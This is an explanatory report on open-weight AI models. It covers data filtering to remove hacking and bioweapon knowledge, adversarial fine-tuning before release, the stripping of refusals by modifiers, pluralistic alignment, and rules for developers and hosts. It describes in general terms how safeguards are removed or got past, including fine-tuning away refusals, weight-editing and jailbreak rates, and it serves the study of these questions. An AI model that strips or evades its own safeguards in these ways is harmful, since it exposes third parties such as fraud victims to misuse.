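OpenAI used a weaker form of filtering for gpt-oss, removing some hazardous material and cutting the text from several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared their biology scores, which were about equally good. o4-mini is a closed model of similar general ability that had received the full amount of biology text. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that halving a model's exposure to a subject has a very different effect from removing the subject.

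Casper and colleagues similarly conclude from several experiments that filtering seems to work when it covers a whole field of science or engineering and to fail when it targets a niche topic within one. A developer worried about a narrow danger may therefore have to remove much harmless text on related topics. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8% to 9% of all documents to suppress one kind of knowledge.

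Teaching a model falsehoods instead has not worked better. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI rewrite the biology texts with errors and added the altered versions to the training data. These often increased the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out of a model's training than biological weapons because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to filter it out in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly three trillion weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks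 in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
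| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Its score was still almost 48 points higher than its predecessor's, compared with 57 points without the cuts, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In Moonshot's own test, a rival open-weight model was already better at hacking.

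Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. The new model therefore started with whatever K3 had already learned about security, so the result does not test pretraining filtering. The scores also don't measure durability, which would require fine-tuning the released model on hacking tasks and recording how quickly it regained the lost 9.5 points. Outsiders have been able to do this since early November, when Moonshot published the weights, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported, though the model's size makes it expensive.

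How much useful ability the model lost is also unclear. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a demanding coding test, so it evidently remained strong at programming after the cuts. Comparing the two versions on defensive work, such as finding flaws in one's own software, would be more informative, because losses are most likely there.

### Developers testing their own models by modifying them

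To judge the risk of an open-weight release, a developer needs to test modified versions of the model as well as the one it plans to publish. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

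They retrained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking competitions. The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It beat human experts on some written questions but did worse than they did at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and led by one point on the other. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

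Retraining the model for hacking did little to improve its ability. The rise in its score on professional-level problems could be due to chance, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches too early.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for "High" risk, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The test was much more demanding than a count of refusals, but it could still have underestimated the danger because the training dataset was small, the tools were basic, and Wallace and colleagues didn't try adding back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't retrain the other open-weight models in the comparison, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

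A release rule based on comparison with existing models can also let risk accumulate. Suppose developers agreed to publish a model only if it was at most three points more dangerous than the best one already available. Ten releases could then raise the level by 30 points without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Their findings also soon became outdated. In 2025 they found that every model they had evaluated was well short of the "High" threshold for hacking, but by the following October an open-weight model was exploiting most of the real flaws in Moonshot's test.

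Few developers have published tests of this kind. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They also found no standard procedure for such tests. Existing toolkits cover only some of the ways to modify a model, and a safeguard that survives one type of modification may fail against another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that summer, treats estimating worst-case behaviour as an unsolved problem.

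Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, recommend simulating such modifications before every major release. They also describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, then customers could use it on the company's servers, and Z.ai published the weights last. Releasing a model in stages gives a developer time to find problems, but it doesn't make the weights harder to change. Abliteration.ai soon based its unrestricted model on GLM-5.3.

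### Why knowledge is easier to protect than values

Filtering pretraining data has worked much less well for behaviour than for scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. In the other group's own experiments, some were easier to manipulate with prompts, possibly because a model needs some familiarity with harmful behaviour to avoid it.

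O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. A scientific fact is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that never sees those documents is unlikely to work out the fact. A disposition, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact. Any model that can write fluently already has most of what it needs to insult someone. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results from both kinds of filtering.

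Data for changing a model's political slant is also easier to get than data for undoing filtering. Filtering is durable largely because a modifier has to replace specialised text that is scarce and needs experts to check. Political opinions are plentiful and easy to write, and Waight and colleagues needed only a few thousand news articles to shift a model's answers about China's government. A developer can't prevent this by removing politics from the training data, because a model that knew nothing about politics would be useless for discussing it and would still learn a slant from the first partisan dataset it was trained on.

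In principle, developers could train a model to resist partisan fine-tuning, much as TAR does for harmful fine-tuning. They would need to score how far a simulated attack had moved the model from neutrality, but people disagree about what neutrality is. Even with an agreed score, the method would have the same weaknesses that outsiders have found in existing defences. Developers therefore have no known way to keep a model politically even-handed, or fair to job applicants, once other people modify it.

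### Whether a lock on values would be desirable

If safeguards survived modification, a company that fine-tuned a model to assess loan applications could not accidentally make it discriminate, and a propagandist could not easily turn a balanced model into a partisan one. People using a modified model would also know more about the model they were using.

But tamper-resistant training would work whatever the developer's values. It needs a set of requests and the answers that the developer wants to preserve. If the requests were about Taiwan and the answers followed Beijing's position, the training would preserve that position. China's rules for AI services prohibit undermining national unity in the same article as promoting terrorism, so a developer could describe protecting either restriction as safety. Perplexity could remove DeepSeek's censorship from R1's English answers only because DeepSeek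 had no effective protection against modification. Hobbyists exploit the same weakness when they remove refusals to help with fraud.

Pretraining filters could serve a censor particularly well, because they keep a model ignorant of chosen subjects. China already bans blocked sources from training data, but R1 could still discuss forbidden subjects once Naseh and colleagues had got around its censorship. Even a more thorough filter would be easier to overcome for history than for biological weapons, because accounts of the Tiananmen crackdown are freely available outside China and anyone could add them to a prompt or a training set. But they would first have to know that something was missing, and a student asking an open-ended question about China in 1989 might not.

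The case for safeguards that survive modification is therefore strongest for technical knowledge that few people need and that could help someone kill many others. Even there, the choice is not neutral, because vaccine researchers may need some of the same knowledge. The case is much weaker for contested values. One benefit of open weights, according to Tse and colleagues, is that people outside the leading laboratories can influence how AI behaves. If developers could lock in their political judgements, a community that disagreed would have to pay to pretrain its own model, and any mistake by the developer would persist in every derivative.

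Outsiders would also need to be able to tell whether a gap in a model's knowledge was left for public safety or for political reasons. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code but withheld the documents it removed. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' documentation often omits even how much data they filtered. Without that information, the two kinds of gap could look much the same to someone who downloads the model.

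## Does free modification amount to pluralistic alignment?

Some defenders of open weights see the freedom to change a model's values as a form of pluralistic alignment in itself, since people with different values can each make a model that suits them. There is better evidence that people have this freedom than that the resulting models match their values. Some national and regional projects have improved how well models work in neglected languages, but there is little evidence that these models reflect local values. Uncensored models mostly do what the user asks, which is different from reflecting a community's values.

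### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a language model can be pluralistic. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

*Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. If asked about the streets, the model would explain the case for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and keeping current access. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Someone has to decide how large that share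 must be, and if the threshold is too low, the model will give fringe claims the same standing as serious ones.

*Steerable pluralism* means that a model faithfully adopts a perspective someone specifies. If told to put people with limited mobility first, the model would judge each option for the streets by that priority and might favour exemptions. Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, since users could ask for a racially hateful one. Specifying a perspective as broad as "rural" or "Muslim" can also lead the model to stereotype.

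*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 50% of residents wanted a broad expansion, 30% wanted exemptions and 20% wanted no change, the model would give those answers in the same proportions when asked repeatedly. This is useful for simulating a survey but less suited to advice, because someone who asks once gets a single answer more or less at random.

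A model can match a population's overall opinion and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of the first and 20% of the second in favour of a proposal. A model that swapped the two figures would get the overall result of 50% right but would be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. They conclude that anyone claiming pluralism must say whose preferences count.

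Sorensen and colleagues define all three forms of pluralism for a single model, whereas free modification produces many models that may each present one view. The result most resembles steerable pluralism, except that users select a perspective by choosing a model instead of writing an instruction. It could easily fail to provide Overton pluralism, because a conservative using a conservative model and a socialist using a socialist one might never see each other's arguments.

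### The argument for free modification

Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored models, defended them in a 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*. He argued that the open models of the time had learned their refusals from ChatGPT's answers, and so reflected American popular culture and law, with a liberal slant. He pointed out that countries, and factions within them, have different values. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he wrote. He called for "composable alignment", in which people start with a model that has no refusals and add values of their own.

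As a case for pluralism, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No developer is entitled to set a model's values for everyone.
2. Open weights let groups set their own.
3. Groups use that freedom.
4. The models people use therefore reflect a wider range of values.

The first premise is persuasive for contested questions, but it leaves room for some limits. Hartford himself thinks a public chatbot should resist answering questions about making bombs or methamphetamine. Sorensen and colleagues want models that people can adapt to many perspectives "within an acceptable range".

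The premise also applies to modifiers. The maker of one uncensored model family has decided how software used by many strangers behaves, and they use it largely because a popular program makes the models easy to install. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that strict licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power, which is a reason to prefer having several private parties make these decisions rather than one. Defenders of free modification can also reply that users are free to choose something else, but this holds only if users have real alternatives, which depends on how much a group can change a model.

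### What a group inherits with its base model

Câmara (2026) argues in *Inherited Weights* that fine-tuning leaves a model's decisive properties in place: its knowledge, its way of splitting text into units, its cultural associations, hidden contents such as memorised documents, and its licence. He relies on earlier studies for the cultural associations, and he overstates how much modified models inherit. Researchers have reversed models' opinions on survey questions by fine-tuning, and shifted their answers about China's government with a few thousand news articles. People who modify models also often replace the licence, whether or not they are entitled to.

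Câmara's own measurements concern the tokenizer, which splits text into the units, or tokens, that a model processes. He counted the tokens needed for 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in each of 31 languages. With the tokenizer of Qwen 2.5, the Hindi text takes 5.2 times as many tokens as the English, and the Yoruba text 4.2 times as many. The model therefore costs more to run in Hindi and can consider only about a fifth as much text at once. A version adapted for Hindi speakers normally still has this problem, because a new tokenizer would mean retraining the model's input layer.

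Câmara also reports that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, is more efficient than the global ones for most of the Latin-script languages he tested from Africa, Asia and the Americas. His figures don't establish this, because each one divides a language's token count by the same tokenizer's count for English, so a tokenizer that handles English badly would also get low ratios. The tokenizers date from 2023 and 2024, so newer base models may handle Hindi and Yoruba better. Câmara founded a company that builds its own models, so he has an interest in persuading buyers that derivatives are not enough.

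Defenders of free modification can argue that inheritance is mostly a benefit, because a community that starts from Qwen gets its grammar, science and programming ability without having to train them, and needs to change only what it objects to. This is a good argument when the community knows what to look for, though even then it can miss things. Perplexity knew what it wanted to remove from R1 and still missed much of it. NurAI, the Malaysian assistant for Muslims, also seems to have kept some of DeepSeek's training.

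Users can sometimes move a model away from its inherited leanings without changing any weights. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared the cultural leanings of eight models with those of six countries and found that the United States was the best match by far. Naming a country in the prompt improved the overall match for seven of the eight models, but when the prompt named France, every model was still closer to the United States than to France. This suggests that some inherited leanings persist even when the prompt explicitly asks for different ones.

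### Models adapted for countries and regions

National and regional projects are the clearest attempts by groups to set a model's values themselves. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested several models that their makers present as national alternatives to American ones. Two were derived from Meta's Llama 3 8B: Typhoon, from the Thai company SCBX, and Nordic-Llama3, from the research centre AI Sweden. The researchers used multiple-choice questions about each country, many from school and citizenship exams, and asked native speakers to rate the models' written answers from 1 to 5.

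| Test | Llama 3 in Thai | Typhoon in Thai | Llama 3 in Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score | 47.1% | 45.8% | 62.4% | 61.4% |
| Fluency | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Cultural fit | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Typhoon wrote much better Thai than Llama did, which matters a great deal to someone who speaks only Thai. Neither derivative showed a better grasp of local culture than Llama did, but the multiple-choice gaps amount to only about three questions in Thai and one in Norwegian, and there were only 15 raters for six countries. AI Sweden built its model for the Nordic languages in general, so it might have done better on a test in Swedish. The adaptation also weakened safety, with jailbreaks succeeding in 15.6% of attempts against Llama 3 and two to three times as often against the two derivatives.

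Results for Southeast Asia are more encouraging but uneven. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a Singaporean project that adapted Nvidia's Nemotron models to the region's languages. The new versions improved on the originals across a broad set of skills, although the gains varied with the task, language and model size. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests inferences about Southeast Asian culture, an earlier SEA-LION model adapted from Google's Gemma scored only slightly higher than a Gemma 3 model, by 87.5% to 87.2% on the ordinary questions and 77.5% to 76.9% on the hard ones. Local projects may have little to add when the base model's training has already covered the region well.

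These tests mainly measure language and cultural knowledge, so they can't show whether an adaptation moved a model towards local opinion on disputed questions. A model could answer every question about Thai etiquette correctly and still refuse requests by Meta's standards, or describe the Thai monarchy as an American newspaper would. Evaluations of professional derivatives have the same limit, since developers usually judge a medical or financial model by its expertise.

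It is also unclear whom a national model represents. SCBX, a company, and AI Sweden, a research centre, chose the training text for their models. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard questionnaire about values, demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as the cultures did (an average gap of 0.31, compared with 0.35). A model with one "Singaporean" outlook would therefore suit many Singaporeans poorly.

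Yao and colleagues also had language models, including regional and culturally fine-tuned ones, play members of each culture. The simulated people varied less than the real ones and generally resembled adults under 45 more than older people. They reflected what participants thought their community expected more than what participants personally valued. A developer who trained a national model on such simulations could end up with one that reflects how people stereotype their own country more than what they value themselves.

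A Thai company probably understands Thai users better than Meta does, and anyone who dislikes Typhoon can modify it again. National models do give users more developers to choose from, but there is much less evidence that they widen the range of values.

### Removing refusals and expressing values

Other modifiers remove refusals without adding anything in their place. The resulting model will write a sermon for one user and a parody of it for another. It reflects the idea that the user should decide, rather than any community's view of religion. This fits the earlier evidence that weight editing removes refusals but leaves moral judgement and political opinions largely unchanged. It also fits the purposes that modifiers advertise, which are far more often general uncensored use and erotic fiction than hateful speech or any other distinct outlook.

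Hartford's first reply is that obedience is itself worth having: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." That is a serious argument about owning a tool, but it doesn't depend on people having different values. His second reply is that removing refusals is only the first step of composable alignment, because a community can't add its own values until the developer's are removed. But SCBX adapted an ordinary Llama model and Perplexity retrained R1 directly, which suggests that this step is often unnecessary. It makes more sense for a community whose values conflict with a particular refusal, such as novelists whose characters do terrible things.

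Deciding what to remove can also introduce the modifier's opinions. Hartford deleted refusals from his training data, along with answers he considered biased. A reader of his essay asked how he recognised bias, and whether removing it would just add his own. This problem is small for refusals, which are easy to identify, but for "biased" answers it is as large as the one he accuses OpenAI of creating.

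An uncensored model might still be easier to steer, since it won't refuse to speak for an unpopular perspective. But a model can speak for a perspective without following it faithfully. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how closely models followed the decision policies of different organisations. In one field, models made about equally accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the policy, so someone who checked only the final answers could not have told which organisation's values a model was applying.

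### What popularity shows

Even if modifiers mean to express values, it isn't clear whose. A few accounts receive most of the downloads of uncensored models, and no community appointed them. Money can also influence which modifiers keep working. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reports that a large venture capital firm has supported people who make such models. A defender of free modification can answer that modifiers are suppliers, not representatives, just as a bookshop can serve customers without sharing their politics if it stocks enough different books. This is a convincing defence of individual choice, but a defender who relies on it gives up the claim that communities are setting the values.

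The supplier argument depends on downloads showing that people choose models whose values they share, but people download models for many other reasons. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) says that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appealed to users because they were free to use and adapt, relatively cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. Choosing R1 for those reasons does not mean that a business endorses its account of Taiwan's history.

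People seldom mention values even when they compare answers directly. Yao and colleagues analysed existing conversations about values or controversial subjects, in which users had picked the better of two responses and explained why. Users cited agreement with the response's values in only 11.4% of explanations, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for accuracy. The share citing values was 5.7% for the quarter of pairs with the most similar values, rose to 15.5% and 13.9% for the middle quarters, and fell to 10.4% for the quarter that differed most.

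Values could have more influence than the explanations show, because an AI classified the explanations and people may respond to values without saying so. A download is still weaker evidence than one of these choices, because it involves no comparison of answers. Searching for "uncensored" does reveal a preference for fewer refusals, but people with opposite politics can share that preference.

### Building pluralism from several models

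Researchers have also tried to combine derivative models into one pluralistic system, as in *Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024). It pairs a large model with six small "community" models, made by fine-tuning a Mistral model on news and social media posts with left-wing, centrist or right-wing leanings. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment. The large model summarises all the comments for Overton pluralism, while for steerable pluralism it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and bases its answer on it.

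For distributional pluralism, the large model reads each comment separately and estimates the probability of each answer. The system then takes a weighted average:

p(answer) = w₁ × p₁(answer) + w₂ × p₂(answer) + … + wₖ × pₖ(answer)

Here k is the number of communities, pᵢ is the large model's estimate after reading community i's comment, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. Suppose three communities make up 30%, 40% and 30% of a city, and their comments lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for expanding the car-free streets. The result is 0.27 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.53, a narrow majority in favour. If the shares were 20%, 40% and 40%, the same comments would give 0.46. Whoever runs the system sets the weights, and these can determine the outcome.

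In the original tests, the system mentioned 27.8% more of the relevant values than the best alternative when built on Llama 2 13B, and 50.3% more when built on ChatGPT. The researchers could also fill gaps by adding models trained on text about particular cultures. A model trained on text about Asian cultures brought the system 5.2% closer to survey results from Japan and India, and one trained on text about African cultures brought it 6.7% closer to results from Nigeria and Kenya. Neither addition affected how well the system matched other countries.

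Even so, the large model's developer kept much of the influence. Only about half of the community models' comments appeared in the final answers, and the large model added about a third of the sentences itself. The communities had no part in the work. Feng and colleagues chose the texts, and each of their cultural models covered a whole continent. They also warn that a hateful group could add its own model.

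Later tests were less favourable. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) asked models to comment on health situations, such as refusing a vaccine, and used software to check what share of the relevant values each answer covered. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) then replaced the community models with personas that DeepSeek's R1 invented for each situation. One was a "Public Health Steward" with a duty to reduce harm to the population. The table combines the results for the seven models that both papers tested.

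| Large model | No special instruction | Instruction to reflect diverse values | Community models | Invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 22.9% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4% | 34.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 25.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4% | 33.0% | 14.8% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3% | 29.4% | 25.1% | 42.7% |
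| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 21.1% |

A simple instruction to reflect diverse values did better than the community models in every case. Zhong and colleagues left that instruction out of their comparison, but it also did better than their personas for four of the seven models. The community models may have done poorly because they were trained on general news, forums and cultural texts, and so could contribute little on medicine. But the personas also did better than the community models on the original, more general test, covering 30.0% of values compared with 22.2%.

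Plural answers therefore don't require modified models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to present several views, and *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) concludes that plural outputs are technically achievable. But a high coverage score doesn't show where the views came from. When R1 invents a steward, a patient and a priest, the views it gives them are estimates, produced by one company's model, of what such people think. The best argument for open weights from these experiments is that a community with its own derivative can at least correct those estimates without the developer's permission.

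### Choices that affect other people

Pluralism is easiest to defend when people choose for themselves. John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict someone's conduct against their will only to prevent harm to others, and much of Hartford's case relies on the same principle. Hartford compares a model to a toaster, a car and a knife, which do what their owners want. This reasoning supports allowing explicit fiction and political opinion more than it supports allowing help with fraud, which harms others.

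*Explicit fiction* mainly affects its reader, if the reader is an adult and the characters are invented adults. A developer may not want its name on such material, but it has little claim to stop people from producing it on their own computers. The case is different when the text sexualises a child or a real person who has not consented. Some sellers of unrestricted models, such as Abliteration.ai, also recognise a limit here.

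*Political opinion* is harder to classify. Someone who asks a partisan model about a tax is much like someone who buys a partisan newspaper. But the people who read posts by Yannic Kilcher's bots on 4chan hadn't chosen the model and didn't know that a model had written the posts. A school or employer that runs a slanted model for its students or staff also takes away their choice. Since people can choose a model for themselves or impose the same one on others, it makes more sense to regulate how a model is used than the political slant of its output.

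*Help with fraud* puts other people at risk by design. The victim of a romance scam has not consented to the scammer's values, and respect for communities does not require a model for swindlers. Hartford would answer that users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are with a knife. A defender could add that language models were little help with fraud in the British government's tests. Both points matter when deciding how much to inconvenience honest users to stop dishonest ones, but fraud still affects people other than the user.

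Removing a model's refusals usually makes it answer harmful requests as well as legitimate ones. A weight edit that lets a novelist generate a murder scene may also let a scammer generate letters to defraud pensioners. A more careful modifier could retrain the model to accept violent fiction and still refuse fraud, but such training can weaken its other refusals, so the modifier would have to test both. Even then, a criminal, a novelist and a bank training its staff might all ask for a sample scam letter in identical words.

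### Leaving or having a say

Someone dissatisfied with an institution can leave it or stay and try to change it, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice". Modifying a model is a form of exit. It requires no majority, so it is especially valuable to minorities who would lose any vote on a shared model's values. A small religious community, for example, can modify its own copy of Llama even if it never persuades Meta to change the original.

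The freedom to modify a model is less useful to people without skills, hardware or training data. Speakers of Yoruba have fewer texts to train on than speakers of English and, with the tokenizers Câmara tested, pay more to process each one. People who switch to a modified model also do nothing for those who stay with the original, including pupils and employees who can't choose. Nor does switching protect them from other people's models. A pensioner who uses a carefully safeguarded assistant can still get a scam call from someone using a model without safeguards.

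Voice would mean that communities help decide how a shared model behaves. The work by Yao and colleagues suggests that this takes more than a questionnaire. They compared participants' questionnaire answers about their general values with how the same people ranked values in specific situations, such as family disputes. The answers predicted which of two values a person would put first only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Communities also differed in which situations they thought revealed people's values. The share of questions about religion and politics was about two percentage points higher among Singaporeans than the average for the four cultures. A developer that wrote its own test questions could miss such concerns.

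A consultation can still overrule a minority, and a developer can ignore the result. Yao and colleagues collected detailed judgements, but no company has to act on them. Exit may help, since a developer has more reason to listen to users who can leave. Consultation and exit also need much of the same material. A community that records how its members would handle real situations can offer the record to a developer, and use it to fine-tune an open-weight model if the developer declines.

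## Rules and points of control for open-weight releases

Romance scams and sexual images made without consent harm people who never chose the model involved, so governments have good reason to regulate modified models even if they leave political opinion alone. They could regulate the developers who publish the weights, the sites that host them, the modifiers who change them, the redistributors who repackage the results, the companies that build products on them, or the people who use those products. Developers and large hosts are the easiest to find and fine, but they don't decide what someone does with a downloaded file. The modifiers who do decide are numerous, and some are anonymous.

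### Developers

A developer has complete control of a model until it publishes the weights and very little afterwards, so the most useful rules for developers apply before release.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose" models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider is whoever develops or commissions the model and first puts it on the EU market under their own name. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, without charging for it, are exempt from most other paperwork.

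This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not the weights are open. Two of these duties fit open-weight models poorly, because protection from theft is pointless once anyone can download the weights, and a developer who can't see how people use their copies will hear about few incidents. Testing before release fits them much better, especially if the developer modifies the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

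Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes as more demanding than their title suggested. A large fine could deter a company like Meta or Alibaba from releasing a model carelessly, but the Commission can't recall the copies people already have.

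A foreign developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from its release. If another company then builds the model into a product for the European market, the European Commission would treat that company as the model's provider. A small European business could therefore have to document a model whose training data it has never seen.

American rules cover fewer developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in 2025, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It has no exemption for open weights, but ordinary developers who modify existing models fall far below the threshold. The federal measures of 2026, including September's White House accord, are voluntary. They may influence what large developers publish, but they don't bind hobbyists.

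China's draft export controls of October 2026 exempt technology that is already public. If the government adopts them in that form, they could affect which new models Chinese companies share abroad, but not the Qwen and DeepSeek models that people elsewhere are already modifying. China's separate content rules cover services offered to the public in China.

#### Licences

Developers can also set conditions in a model's licence. To qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission says a licence does not qualify if it allows only research, or if it requires a company to seek further permission once it has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek such permission.

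Developers may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. A ban on using a model for fraud should meet these conditions, but a ban on using it to criticise a government would be hard to defend.

Developers are mainly responsible for enforcing their licences, by complaining to hosts or going to court. Modifiers often loosen a licence's terms, and many commercial uncensored services ignore them. Licences probably have most effect on companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, including many legitimate users. A vaguely worded restriction might lead a hospital to reject a model without deterring scammers.

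### Hosts

A host can remove a model from its site without a court order. The AI Act puts little pressure on hosts to do so, because under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's site is the provider. Hosts may have duties under other laws, which the guidelines don't cover.

Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The policy forbids content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. Hugging Face also requires uploaders to reduce the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, though this duty may apply only to users in Australia.

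#### One removal among thousands

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified model that its maker had explicitly advertised for offensive hacking. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed, and many were still there in November, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Those remaining included other unrestricted models by the same person and several that other people had advertised for cyberattacks. The company did not respond when asked why it had removed one and left the others.

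Much of this is consistent with a policy based on what a model is designed for. Removing refusals does not show that the modifier wanted to help criminals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a refusal-removal tool, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". But a design test can't explain why models openly advertised for attacks stayed online. Either Hugging Face had not noticed them or it was applying another, unpublished standard.

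GitHub faces the same problem with software for making synthetic media. According to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub looks at a project in context, including how its makers configure and market it, what its documentation contains and what support they offer. This distinguishes a general model from one sold as a fraud kit better than searching for the word "uncensored" would. But a modifier can easily evade this review by deleting the incriminating sentence from the description and leaving the weights unchanged.

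Hugging Face bases much of its policy on consent, according to its *Announcing our new Community Policy*. Consent is a workable test for a model that produces sexual images of a named actress who never agreed to them, but it helps little with a text model that will answer almost anything, because whether anyone is harmed, and who, depends on what each user asks. Enforcement has been poor even in the clearer case. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the site's policy.

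#### What removal achieves

When one host bans a collection of models, users can move it to another faster than hosts can coordinate. Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Its users organised an archive, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face. Payment companies can thus pressure a host into banning models, although nobody elected them to decide which models are acceptable.

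Taking down uncensored models can still reduce casual use. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone was a different matter. Models in convenient libraries are popular, which supports his point because it suggests that many people use whatever is easiest to install. No one has measured whether takedowns reduce crime.

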